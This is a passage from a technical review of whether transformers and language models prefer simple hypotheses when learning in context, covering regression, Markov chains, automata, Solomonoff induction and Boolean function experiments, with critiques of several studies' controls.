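They drew the $D$ frequency vectors $\omega_i$ from a standard Gaussian and the shifts $\delta_i$ at random, and kept both fixed throughout training. As in the sine-wave tasks of Elmoznino and colleagues, only the weights of the waves varied between tasks, so the network could store the frequencies in its parameters. Least squares on the $D$ waves gives the posterior mean.

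The transformer did well with one or four inputs, even when $D$ was large. With ten inputs, its error was far higher than that of least squares and hardly fell after about 15 examples.

A likely reason is that each example becomes less informative about nearby points as the number of input dimensions grows. When $D$ is large, the correlation between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$ is approximately $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2}$. Averaged over random pairs of points, this is 0.58 in one dimension, 0.11 in four and 0.004 in ten. Comparing the query with earlier points is then almost useless, so the network has to compute the waves accurately and solve for their weights. This supports the explanation that fast-changing functions are hard in themselves. Panwar and colleagues report only the size of the errors, not the shape of the predicted functions, so their results do not reveal a preference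 for smooth functions.

### How attention learns a level of smoothness

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, show how a single attention head can acquire a preference for smoothness from its training tasks. Their measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of distance between inputs. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, the trained head's prediction is a weighted average of the labels:

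$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_i y_i\,e^{-w\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2/2}}{\sum_i e^{-w\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2/2}}$$

During training, the model learns the number $w$, which controls how quickly an example's weight falls with its distance from the query. At a distance of 0.5, an example has 61% of the weight of one at the query itself when $w=4$, but less than 1% when $w=40$. A small $w$ gives a wide window, which averages out noise but blurs rapid changes in the function. Collins and colleagues prove that the best $w$ grows with the Lipschitz constant of the training functions and with the number of examples, and shrinks as the noise increases. Linear attention cannot make this adjustment, because rescaling its parameters multiplies every example's weight by the same factor.

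They then tested heads on cosine functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1. A head trained on straight-line functions with the same maximum slope did well, while heads trained on cosines that varied ten times faster or slower did badly. The head had learned how smooth the functions were but not their shape. It also uses the same window for every prompt, whereas Panwar and colleagues' mixture-trained network found the right frequencies as examples accumulated.

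Deeper networks can also learn functions that are not smooth. Panwar and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer on sums of Haar wavelets, which are step functions. Its errors closely followed those of the exact posterior mean.

Transformers also do not reliably fall back on a smooth function when a prompt is unfamiliar. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a network on an equal mixture of straight lines and sine waves. It predicted either kind well, but its predictions became erratic when the true function was the sum of a line and a wave that both contributed substantially. They also trained on sine waves with an average frequency of 1 and tested much higher and much lower frequencies. Performance deteriorated sharply once the frequencies were rare enough in training. A general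 preference for slowly varying functions should have helped with the very low frequencies.

No one appears to have directly repeated the frequency test in 2025 or 2026. The closest later result, *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), is about a transformer's internal representations, not the function it predicts. It proves that these representations converge to low-frequency patterns as the context and the number of layers grow. This convergence could be a source of simplicity within the architecture, but the proof assumes certain properties of the attention patterns and does not establish whether training produces them.

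## Markov chains, grammars and automata

A Markov chain prompt is one long sequence of symbols, without the separate inputs and outputs of a regression prompt. The network has to learn the rule that gives the probabilities of the next symbol. In a chain of order $s$, these probabilities depend only on the last $s$ symbols, called the history. An alphabet of $V$ symbols has $V^s$ possible histories, and each needs $V-1$ free probabilities because the probabilities for one history add up to one. The classes are nested, since every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference. A sequence from an order-1 chain therefore fits both classes, and the network's predictions show which one it uses.

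### Predicting by counting

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained transformers on random order-1 chains. Each sequence came from a new chain, and every set of next-symbol probabilities was equally likely. The ideal prediction then needs only counts. If the current history has occurred $N$ times before and symbol $j$ came next $c_j$ times, the posterior mean gives that symbol the probability

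$$\frac{c_j+1}{N+V}$$

The added one works like a single imaginary observation of each symbol, and matters less as real observations accumulate. The same formula holds for higher orders with longer histories. For the sequence a b c c b a a b, the three lowest orders give different predictions:

| Order | History | Counts of a, b, c | Predicted probabilities of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3, 3, 2 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.27 |
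| 1 | b | 1, 0, 1 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 |
| 2 | a b | 0, 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |

Two layers of attention can compute the order-1 frequencies. In the first layer, each position attends to the previous position and copies its symbol. In the second layer, the last position attends to every position whose copied symbol matches the current one, and averages the symbols found there. In the example, the current symbol is b. The third and sixth positions follow a b and hold c and a, so the average is half a and half c. An induction head is a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies the symbol that came next. Edelman and colleagues call the averaging version a statistical induction head. Their trained two-layer networks came close to the ideal loss and had this attention pattern. One-layer networks did not learn the task.

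The networks learned simpler predictors first. They began by giving all symbols equal probability, moved quickly to order-0 counts, stayed there for a long time, and then switched abruptly to order-1 counts. On order-2 chains, a network with three attention heads per layer went through order 0 and order 1 before reaching order 2. Networks with a single head per layer never got past order 1.

The simpler predictor seems to slow training. When Edelman and colleagues changed the training chains so that the overall symbol frequencies carried no information, the networks learned order-1 counts much faster, even when tested on the original chains. In a simplified model, the gradient at first pushes the first layer towards the current symbol, and pushes it towards the previous symbol only once the second layer has begun to match symbols, which may explain the slowdown. These results concern how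 the weights change during training. They aren't evidence about how a network chooses between orders in context, because the finished network uses order-1 counts on every sequence.

### Two orders in one training mixture

Deora and colleagues created that choice by training networks on chains of two equally common orders, with three symbols. A six-layer network trained on orders 1 and 3 with sequences of 300 symbols, and a two-layer network trained on orders 1 and 2 with sequences of 200. The researchers then gave the networks sequences from new chains and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions and the raw counts of each order. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

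Both networks' predictions matched the order of the chain that generated the sequence. For order-1 chains, the predictions were closest to order-1 counts, although higher-order counts could describe these chains equally well. For the more complex chains, they were closest to order-3 or order-2 counts.

Only the order-1 sequences test for a preference, and short ones test it best. As an order-1 sequence gets longer, its order-3 counts converge to its order-1 counts, so a network makes nearly the same predictions with either. Deora and colleagues trained a network on 400-symbol sequences of orders 1 and 3, then tested it at different lengths. On order-1 sequences, its predictions were close to those from order-1 counts at every length, and far from those from order-3 counts when the sequence was short.

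### The cost of extra parameters

Bayes' rule explains this result without any preference in the architecture. Both orders are equally common in training, so the odds between them depend only on their marginal likelihoods, which have a simple approximation for long sequences. Let $d$ be the number of free probabilities and $\hat P$ the chain whose probabilities equal the observed frequencies, which is the best-fitting one. Close to $\hat P$, the log-likelihood of a sequence $X$ of $T$ symbols falls off quadratically:

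$$\log p(X\mid P)\approx\log p(X\mid\hat P)-\frac{T}{2}(P-\hat P)^\top J\,(P-\hat P)$$

Here $J$ describes the curvature per symbol. Only chains within a distance of roughly $1/\sqrt T$ from $\hat P$ in each of the $d$ directions fit the sequence well. Averaging over all chains therefore multiplies the best likelihood by a factor proportional to $T^{-d/2}$. Write $L_s$ for the log-likelihood of the best-fitting chain of order $s$, and $d_s$ for its number of free probabilities. Taking logarithms and dropping the terms that do not grow with $T$ gives

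$$\log p(X\mid s)\approx L_s-\tfrac12\,d_s\log T$$

Each free probability thus adds a penalty of half of $\log T$. With three symbols and $T=300$, the penalty is $3\log 300\approx17$ nats for the 6 free probabilities of an order-1 chain and $27\log 300\approx154$ nats for the 54 of an order-3 chain. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The order-3 class makes up some of the difference by overfitting chance patterns in the sequence, which gains it about half a nat per extra parameter, or 24 nats. Order 1 is still ahead by about 113 nats.

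The real margin is much smaller, because the formula treats every probability as if all 300 symbols had helped to estimate it. An order-3 chain has 27 histories, so each occurs only about 11 times. For the uniform distribution over chains there is an exact formula. The symbols that follow one history have the probability

$$\frac{(V-1)!\,\prod_j c_j!}{(N+V-1)!}$$

If all histories occur equally often, the average penalties are about 13 and 68 nats instead of 17 and 154. Order 1 is then ahead by about 30 nats after accounting for overfitting. The odds in its favor are still around ten trillion to one, so a Bayesian learner would use order-1 counts almost exclusively.

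For sequences from order-3 chains, the two calculations give different answers. A randomly drawn set of three probabilities has an average entropy of 0.83 nats. An order-1 model averages over nine such sets, and the resulting mixture is nearly uniform, with an entropy of about 1.05 nats. The order-3 class therefore gains roughly 0.2 nats per symbol, or 60 over the whole sequence. Even with the 24 nats from overfitting, that is less than the 137-nat difference between the approximate penalties, so the $\log T$ formula would favor order 1. The exact formula favors order 3 by about 30 nats, and the trained network did use order-3 counts. Deora and colleagues state the approximation only for large $T$, where the gain in fit always eventually exceeds the penalty because the gain grows in proportion to $T$ and the penalty only with $\log T$.

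Some of their other results do not fit the Bayesian calculation. They varied the share of order-1 sequences in training from 10% to 90%. For an exact Bayesian learner, a share of 90% shifts the log odds by only $\log 9\approx2.2$ nats, negligible next to a margin of 30. But order-3 counts became harder for the networks to learn as the share of order-1 sequences grew, and with very uneven mixtures the networks tended to use order-1 counts for order-3 sequences too. Larger training batches reduced the problem. Order-1 counts were easy to learn even when the share of order-1 sequences was 10%. A network with hidden vectors of only 30 numbers learned order-1 counts but not order-3 counts, and LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, needed far more capacity than transformers to distinguish the two orders. So limited training and limited capacity both favour the simpler predictor more than the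 task distribution justifies.

### Training on the higher order alone

Transformers do not appear to favour low orders by nature, since networks trained only on higher-order chains did not fall back on order-1 counts when those were sufficient. Deora and colleagues trained one network on order-3 chains and another on order-2 chains, then tested both on order-1 sequences. Each network's predictions were closest to counts of the order on which it had trained. The regression version gave the same result. A network trained only on functions of all 10 inputs stayed closest to least squares on all 10, even when just five of them affected the output.

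This is what the posterior mean predictor would do. In the training distribution, the probabilities for each order-3 history are drawn independently, so what follows "a a b" carries no information about what follows "c a b". The chance that all nine histories ending in b share the same probabilities is zero, so the learner gains nothing by pooling their counts, however similar they look.

The control is the most informative of these experiments because it separates the effect of the architecture from that of the training tasks. The transformers preferred the lower order only when training had included chains of that order. Deora and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection may be inherent to transformers trained on diverse tasks, and the control indicates that the diverse tasks are the essential part of that claim. The GPT-4 experiment did not control the training data in this way,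 so it cannot show whether the same holds for language models.

A later experiment shows that whether the same attention circuit falls back on shorter histories depends on training. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, point out that real attention weights are finite, so an induction head also gives some weight to partial matches. In their construction, an earlier position gets weight $e^{\beta m}$, where $m$ is the number of symbols on which its history agrees with the current one. In the sequence a b c c b a a b, the current order-2 history is "a b". It has one full match, followed by c, and two partial matches, followed by a and b. The other three positions, which hold c, b and a, have histories that don't match at all. With $e^\beta=4$, the full match has weight 16, the partial matches 4 each and the others 1 each, so c gets a probability of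 $17/27=0.63$. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of c approaches one, while $\beta=0$ gives plain order-0 frequencies.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer networks on order-2 chains with five symbols, drawn from two distributions. In one, the next-symbol probabilities for different histories were independent, as in Deora and colleagues' experiments. In the other, histories that ended in the same symbol had similar next-symbol probabilities, so data from one history could help predict what followed another. Networks trained on the second distribution used this information by spreading attention over partial matches, with more weight on a match to the latest symbol than on a match to the older one. They also predicted better than any method that adds a fixed constant to the counts.

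When histories were independent and every sequence started with a fixed marker, the networks attended to full matches and to the marker, which had the same effect as the imaginary observations in the ideal formula. Without the marker, they used partial matches, which carried no information about the current history but were the available way to keep a few observations from producing extreme predictions. An experimenter who saw only the predictions could mistake this for a preference for shorter histories.

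### Orders missing from training

Deora and colleagues also took the network trained on chains of orders 1 and 3 and tested it on chains of orders 2 and 4. On order-4 sequences it used order-3 counts, the highest order it had learned. On order-2 sequences it avoided order-1 counts, which cannot describe such a chain, but its predictions were about equally close to order-2 and order-3 counts. At 300 symbols, the relative gap between these two distances was 0.11. The gap between the closest and second-closest counts was 1.6 on order-1 sequences and 1.1 on order-3 sequences.

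An exact Bayesian learner with the same training tasks would have no order-2 class to choose. By the calculation above, it should put nearly all its weight on order 3, so its predictions should be clearly closest to order-3 counts. The near tie suggests that the network pools some evidence across histories that share their last two symbols. Partial matching in the attention heads would do this, but Deora and colleagues did not check for it. If pooling is the cause, the network's in-context prior is somewhat broader than its pretraining task distribution and leans slightly towards the simpler order.

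### Two small grammars

A probabilistic context-free grammar generates strings by repeatedly replacing symbols according to rules, each with its own probability. These grammars can describe nested structure, such as matching brackets, that no Markov chain can. The grammars in Deora and colleagues' test are much simpler and contain no nesting. Each string consists of two-letter blocks followed by an end marker. The complex grammars use the blocks ab, ba, aa and bb, while the simple grammars use only ab and ba. After each block, the grammar either adds another or stops, so a complex grammar has four free probabilities and a simple one has two.

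The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 50 symbols from both simple and complex grammars. The test strings had one block each, and the network had to predict what followed the first letter of a new string. A simple grammar allows only *b* after the first *a*, whereas a complex one also allows a second *a*. The network's predictions matched the simple grammar when the context came from a simple grammar, and were closer to the complex grammar when it came from a complex one.

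Suppose that a context holds $n$ strings, all of them ab or ba. If each set of block probabilities comes from a uniform distribution, the odds in favour of the simple grammar are

$$\frac{(n+2)(n+3)}{6}$$

The test contexts have room for 16 complete strings, which gives odds of 57 to 1. After two strings the odds are only about 3 to 1, so even an ideal learner would be unsure. The network's predictions got worse on very short contexts for both kinds of grammar. The experiment reproduces the Markov-chain result on a different kind of data, but provides little evidence about grammars of realistic size.

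### Random regular languages

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a richer class of sources, finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves to another state each time it emits a symbol. The languages these machines generate are called regular. The paper used random automata with 4 to 12 states and 4 to 18 symbols. Each state had one to four available symbols, all equally likely. Each context contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton and averaged about 380 symbols. The test automata were new.

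For these sources, the number of states and the Markov order can give opposite rankings. For example, a machine with only two states can emit any number of a's but emit b's only in pairs. After "abbb" the next symbol must be b, while after "abbbb" it can be either. To tell these cases apart, a predictor has to know whether the run of b's is odd or even. Because the run can have any length, no fixed length of history is always enough to predict the next symbol.

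Akyürek and colleagues compared ten architectures, including transformers, LSTMs, Mamba and several convolution-based networks. Transformers predicted best across a range of training set sizes. Most of the others did worse than simple counting unless they had very large training sets, although nearly all of them could learn to recall which symbol had been paired with another earlier in the prompt. No architecture succeeded with a single layer. Transformers kept improving with more layers, while the others began to overfit.

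The researchers then examined the attention heads of an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer. The heads in the second and third layers attended to the previous symbol, which gave later layers access to the two symbols before each position. The head in the fifth layer attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest pair. The researchers call this kind of induction head, which works on order-2 histories, an n-gram head. It did not single out the earlier positions at which the automaton had been in the same state, which a head that tracked the automaton should do.

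The predictions also resembled those of counting methods. Akyürek and colleagues measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Over the first 100 symbols, a 12-layer transformer's predictions differed by an average of 0.21 from those of a predictor that uses the last two symbols, 0.31 from those of an algorithm that fits an automaton to the context, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. The closest match, at 0.16, was a small network that received only counts for histories of up to two symbols and had learned how to combine them.

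Adding such heads by hand to weaker architectures tested whether counting explains the transformers' advantage. With 2,500 training contexts, a transformer's distance from the true probabilities was 0.203 over the whole test set. A network called GLA, which uses a form of linear attention, started at 0.624. With heads for histories of one, two and three symbols it reached 0.207. The same heads also helped on ordinary text, where they reduced the perplexity of a transformer with 340 million parameters by 6.7%. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word.)

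### Why transformers count short histories

When a transformer counts short histories instead of inferring an automaton, the length of those histories depends on the size of the network. In Akyürek and colleagues' comparison, a two-layer transformer was closer to counts for one-symbol histories (distance 0.20) than for two-symbol ones (0.25), while the 12-layer transformer was closer to counts for the longer histories. Similarly, Edelman and colleagues' single-head networks stopped at order 1 on order-2 chains. A limit on what the attention circuit can compute would produce this pattern. A preference for simpler explanations may also seem to explain the use of short histories, but given the same evidence, it should not weaken whenever a network gets more layers or heads.

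The transformers may also rely on counts of short histories because their contexts are short. Most long histories occur rarely or never within 100 symbols, so even a learner that knew all about automata might rely mainly on short histories at first. A comparison with the ideal predictor would show how much of the counting is justified, but that predictor has to average over every possible automaton, and no efficient algorithm for this is known. Some evidence suggests that the transformers represent more than counts. Probes trained on their activations could detect whether two positions came from the same automaton state, and did so better than probes for the other architectures, though the transformers may not use this information.

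The limits of the mechanism seem to explain more of the counting than a preference for simplicity does. A clearer test would use contexts that fit both a small automaton with long memory and a large one with short memory. A network that preferred few states would make the small automaton's predictions, while one that could only count short histories would make the large automaton's.

### Training on random programs

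Description length can also enter through the training data. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on the outputs of random computer programs. If the bits of a program come from fair coin flips, a particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The total probability of a sequence that starts with $x$ is then

$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

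where $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and the sum covers all programs whose output begins with $x$. Predicting with $M$ is called Solomonoff induction. If a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program both reproduce the context but disagree about the next symbol, the shorter one counts $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as much. A network that learned this distribution perfectly would follow Occam's razor, but only because the experimenter had written it into the tasks.

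Solomonoff induction cannot be computed exactly, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limited the programs' length, running time and output. They also sampled instructions unevenly, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. They prove that under mild conditions the resulting predictor is still universal, meaning it covers every computable source. But uneven sampling changes which programs are likely, and so which sequences count as simple.

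They report that larger networks predicted better and that large transformers trained on program outputs did well on other tasks. The networks' predictions for programs can't be compared to an exact answer, but their predictions for another data source can, namely Markov chains whose order varies from one history to the next. On sequences of 256 symbols, both large transformers and large LSTMs matched an algorithm that averages exactly over all such chains with histories of up to 24 symbols. This is stronger evidence of Bayesian averaging over simple and complex sources than Deora and colleagues' comparison with raw counts.

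Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, likewise look for the origin of in-context learning in the data, specifically in the compositional structure of language, which builds long expressions from reusable parts. According to Akyürek and colleagues, models in Hahn and Goyal's setting recognise languages from a fixed set seen in training, while the random automata test whether models can learn new ones.

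Real networks only approximate the ideal predictor, and their errors can fall mostly on complex sources. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average training loss is within $\eta$ bits of the optimum. For a source with probability $w$ in training, the ideal predictor's total squared error over an endless sequence is at most about $\log(1/w)$. The approximation can add an error of order $\eta/w$, a bound they prove is tight. If the shortest program for a source has 20 bits, $w$ is about one in a million. The ideal predictor's total error is then at most about 14, but a predictor only 0.01 bits from the optimum could have an error of around 10,000.

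The extra error is only of order $\eta$ when averaged over the training distribution, so it would barely show in the training loss. A network trained on random programs could therefore handle simple sources almost perfectly and fail on complex ones, giving it a stronger preference for simplicity than its data has. The theorem establishes how bad such a predictor can be but not whether gradient descent produces one. Li and Teng also show that the extra error grows at most in proportion to how much more common a source is at test time than in training, and they suggest adding synthetic examples of rare but important tasks to the training data.

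## Learning Boolean functions from the prompt

A Boolean function takes a string of bits and returns 0 or 1. For small functions, experimenters can easily compute the number of relevant inputs, the average sensitivity and the length of the shortest formula, so they can compare these measures of simplicity exactly. Transformers learn some classes of Boolean functions from their prompts perfectly and others not at all, and none of the three measures predicts which classes they learn.

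### Networks trained on a single class

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, followed the training procedure of Garg and colleagues but replaced the regression functions with Boolean ones. They trained a separate network on each of 12 tasks, including these classes:

- A conjunction is an AND of literals, where a literal is an input or its negation. For example, $x_2\wedge\bar x_6\wedge x_7$ outputs 1 only if inputs 2 and 7 are 1 and input 6 is 0.
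- A disjunction is an OR of literals.
- A DNF formula (short for disjunctive normal form) is an OR of conjunctions, here always three of them.
- A majority function outputs 1 if more than half of its relevant inputs are 1.
- A parity outputs 1 if an odd number of its relevant inputs are 1. The parity of two inputs is XOR.

The score was accuracy on the last string in each prompt, averaged over 1,280 prompts. The baselines were a constant answer, nearest neighbours (which predicts from the labels of the most similar strings), and a small feedforward network trained by gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.

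| Class | Inputs | Strings in prompt | Constant answer | Nearest neighbours | Feedforward network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 28 | 70 | 69.9% | 81.3% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
| Disjunctions | 28 | 70 | 69.8% | 80.3% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| DNF, three terms | 28 | 100 | 55.6% | 80.4% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Majority | 28 | 100 | 55.5% | 67.8% | 84.0% | 91.5% |
| XOR of two inputs | 10 | 140 | 50.6% | 81.7% | 100.0% | 53.7% |
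| Parity of three inputs | 20 | 140 | 50.0% | 55.3% | 50.2% | 49.1% |
| Parity of any inputs | 20 | 140 | 49.2% | 49.2% | 50.6% | 50.6% |

Most of this pattern also appears in other architectures. An LSTM and Hyena, a network based on long convolutions, also scored 100% on conjunctions and close to 50% on parities.

The prompts contained more than enough information to solve the parity tasks. A parity is a linear function in which only the remainder after division by two counts,

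$$f(x)=\sum_i s_i x_i \bmod 2$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise. Each example gives one equation for the unknown $s_i$, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, solves them once 20 of the equations are independent. For XOR of two inputs out of ten, there are only 45 possible functions. Any two of them disagree on half of all strings, so after ten random examples an average of $44/2^{10}\approx0.04$ wrong functions remain. The transformer had 139 examples and did little better than guessing.

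### Why these accuracies do not rank functions by simplicity

Transformers do not always learn simple classes better than complex ones. Bhattamishra and colleagues tested majority functions in which each of the 28 inputs was relevant with probability 0.3, so a typical function had eight or nine relevant inputs. A majority of nine bits has an average sensitivity of 2.46, compared with 2 for XOR. The majority functions are therefore more complex than XOR by both measures, and they also have much longer formulas, yet the transformer learned them far better. The number of functions in a class does not explain the results either, since there are about 23 trillion conjunctions of 28 inputs.

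The failure on XOR seems to come from weight training, since parity is notoriously hard to learn this way. Flipping one random bit out of ten changes the XOR label only a fifth of the time, so nearest neighbours reach 82%. The transformer scored 100% on another of the 12 tasks, in which a nearest-neighbour rule on ten-bit strings generated the labels. So there are weights that would do much better than chance on XOR, but training did not produce them.

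Success on conjunctions is no evidence of a preference for simplicity, because the network never had to choose between a simple class and a complex one. In training, it saw only conjunctions. Even among conjunctions, the ideal predictor can favour the longer formula. Suppose input 3 has been 0 in every positive example, meaning every example labelled 1. The conjunction may contain $\bar x_3$, or input 3 may be irrelevant and have been 0 by chance. Bhattamishra and colleagues included each negated input with probability 0.15 and left the input out with probability 0.7. They also altered 30% of the strings to satisfy the conjunction, leaving the irrelevant bits random. After $m$ positive examples, and ignoring the negative ones, the probability that $\bar x_3$ belongs to the conjunction is therefore about

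$$\frac{0.15}{0.15+0.7\times2^{-m}}$$

This is 0.30 after one positive example and 0.63 after three. From then on, the ideal predictor favors the longer conjunction, even though the shorter one still fits every label.

The transformer needed about as many examples as the classical algorithm for learning conjunctions, which starts with all the literals and deletes each one that a positive example contradicts. This algorithm always predicts with the longest conjunction that fits the examples. The similar learning curves are not evidence that the transformer prefers short formulas, though they also do not prove that it runs this algorithm.

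### Teaching sequences and intermediate steps

The choice of examples affects what a network learns as much as the choice of functions does. A teaching sequence is a set of examples that only one function in the class fits. For the conjunction $x_1\wedge\bar x_3$ on four inputs, 1000 → 1 and 1101 → 1 show that inputs 2 and 4 are irrelevant. 0000 → 0 shows that $x_1$ is necessary, and 1010 → 0 shows that $\bar x_3$ is necessary. In general, a conjunction of $k$ literals needs $k+2$ examples.

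Bhattamishra and colleagues trained new networks on prompts that began with the shortest teaching sequence and continued with ordinary examples. On all five classes they tried, including DNF formulas and sparse parities, the transformers were almost perfectly accurate as soon as the teaching sequence ended, while feedforward networks trained on the same few examples were not.

A teaching sequence removes the difficult part of learning a parity, which is searching for the inputs that matter. If exactly two inputs matter, the examples 1000000000 → 1 and 0001000000 → 1 identify them as inputs 1 and 4. The result suggests that the transformer can compute XOR once the examples identify the relevant inputs. Because only one function in the class fits a teaching sequence, the result is not evidence about a preference for simplicity.

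Networks trained on ordinary conjunction prompts could not take advantage of teaching sequences and needed more examples. An exact Bayesian learner would have been certain of the function after seeing the teaching sequence, since no other conjunction fits it. These networks had therefore learned a procedure that works on typical prompts but is less accurate than the posterior mean on unusually informative ones. Networks trained only with teaching sequences did badly without them. A network trained on an equal mixture of the two prompt types came close to the best performance on both, much as the mixture-trained networks in the Markov-chain experiments learned to use counts of either order.

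Intermediate steps also make XOR learnable. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, trained transformers on some of the 45 XOR functions and tested them on the others. With ordinary labels, accuracy on the new functions stayed only slightly above chance, no matter how many functions they used in training. When they instead gave two outputs for each string, one relevant bit and then the XOR of both relevant bits, accuracy on the new functions became nearly perfect. The extra output splits one hard search into two easy ones, because the network can first find the input bit that always equals the first output, and then the input bit that accounts for the difference between the two outputs.

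Some pretrained transformers can learn parity from ordinary labels. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) tested version 2 of TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, on the parity of all ten inputs, and found that 127 of the 1,024 strings were enough for an accuracy above 99%. All the inputs matter in this task, so the model does not have to find the relevant ones, and the result does not directly address the failure on XOR. But parity has the highest possible average sensitivity, and many smoother functions fit the same 127 examples. TabPFN's predictions followed parity anyway, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for low sensitivity in context.

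### Language models and nearest neighbours

Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested models pretrained on text. They froze the weights of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained only small new networks at its input and output. On conjunctions, this model did better than nearest neighbours but did not reach the near-perfect accuracy of the fully trained transformers. On the nearest-neighbour task it was almost perfect, and some of its attention heads attended to the label of the most similar earlier string. A transformer of the same size with frozen random weights stayed near chance, so pretraining on text must have produced something useful for the task.

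They then gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B the strings as ordinary text, with a short instruction to act as a learning algorithm. For each number of examples, they tested 100 random conjunctions and 100 random majority functions. With up to seven inputs, all three models did at least as well as nearest neighbours. With 15 inputs, GPT-4 still did slightly better than nearest neighbours.

Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that the models must have learned from the examples, because there are $2^{128}$ Boolean functions of seven bits and no model could have memorised them all. But the test used only conjunctions and majorities, and seven inputs allow just 2,187 conjunctions and at most 128 majorities. A model biased towards familiar logical rules could therefore beat nearest neighbours by searching a fairly short list. The researchers make no claim about which method the models use,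 and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the models favour simple rules or compare similar strings.

### GPT-4 on copying and majority

Deora and colleagues tested directly for a preference in GPT-4 with prompts it could answer by copying the first bit or by taking the majority of three bits. They used strings of five, six and seven bits, varied the number of examples, and ran 50 prompts per setting. They took the most probable token as the answer. When both functions fitted the examples, GPT-4's answers followed the first bit. In the control prompts, which were meant to require majority, its answers agreed more often with majority.

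Copying has a shorter formula than majority, depends on fewer inputs, and has lower sensitivity, so the experiment cannot show which kind of simplicity matters. The copied bit is also always the first, so a model that tended to rely on the start of a string would give the same answers.

The control has a more serious flaw. As Deora and colleagues describe it, majority and copying give different labels for every example in these prompts. The examples are labeled by majority, so negating the first bit always gives the correct label. With majority taken over bits 2, 4 and 5, two such examples are 01010 → 1 and 10001 → 0. Majority and copying also differ on the query, so negation gives the same answer there as majority.

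So a function of one input also explains these examples, although Deora and colleagues say that only the complex function can. The control therefore fails to establish that GPT-4 can learn majority from examples, which was its purpose. Adding examples on which the two functions agree, such as 11010 → 1, would fix the control by ruling out both the first bit and its negation.

Similarity between strings could also explain part of the result. Suppose the query is 01010, for which copying gives 0 and majority gives 1, and the context contains every string on which the two functions agree. Three of these strings differ from the query in a single bit: 11010 → 1, 00010 → 0 and 01000 → 0. Two of the three have the answer 0, so a nearest-neighbour predictor would answer 0, as copying does. It would agree with copying on three quarters of the ambiguous queries, those where the three majority bits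 are not all equal. In the control prompts, every example that differs from the query in one bit has the majority answer. A nearest-neighbour predictor would therefore tend to give the same answers as GPT-4 in both conditions, without learning a rule. If GPT-4 copied on well over three quarters of the ambiguous queries, similarity could not be the whole explanation.

This relationship between similarity and simplicity holds more generally. When two functions depend on separate inputs, each single-bit change that alters only one of them produces an example that supports the other. Nearest neighbours therefore tend to favour the function with the lower sensitivity.

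### Formula length and accuracy

In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) measured simplicity by formula length. Their prompts define a made-up word, "bnik", through examples about people who have some of a set of objects. For instance, if Alice has 10 of 15 apples, the prompt includes whether she has "bnik" of them. The hidden concept might be "less than half".

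The complexity of a concept is the number of operators in its shortest formula, where the operators are comparisons, multiplication, AND and OR. "Less than 5" has one operator. "Between 5 and 10" has three, since it combines two comparisons with an AND. The researchers discarded concepts that were nearly equivalent to a simpler one, because a model could score well on those by learning the simpler concept. They sampled 18 concepts at each of five levels of complexity. Each prompt had 10 positive and 10 negative examples, and each concept had 1,000 test prompts.

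Accuracy fell as formulas got longer. It averaged 83% at the lowest level of complexity and 66% at the highest for Google's Gemma 2 9B, and 90% and 74% for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. The correlation between complexity and average accuracy was −0.96 for Gemma 2 9B, −0.90 for Gemma 2 27B, −0.88 for Qwen2-7B and −0.85 for Qwen2-72B. The Qwen2-72B correlation was not statistically significant ($p=0.065$). The reported p-values match a correlation over five points, one average per level. Averaging hides the differences between concepts of equal length, so formula length is probably less strongly correlated with accuracy on individual concepts.

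Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a bias for simplicity similar to that of human learners, who also find concepts with longer formulas harder. But these concepts can be harder for other reasons. For example, "between 20 and 60" has two boundaries, while "more than 20" has one. A nearest-neighbour learner makes most of its mistakes near boundaries, so it would also do worse on "between 20 and 60", even though it does not use formulas. Wang and colleagues do not report such a baseline. The longer formulas also involve more arithmetic, since the first level compares a number with a constant and the second compares it with a fraction of the total. Lower accuracy on complex concepts also does not show that a model would choose a simple concept over a complex one that fits equally well.

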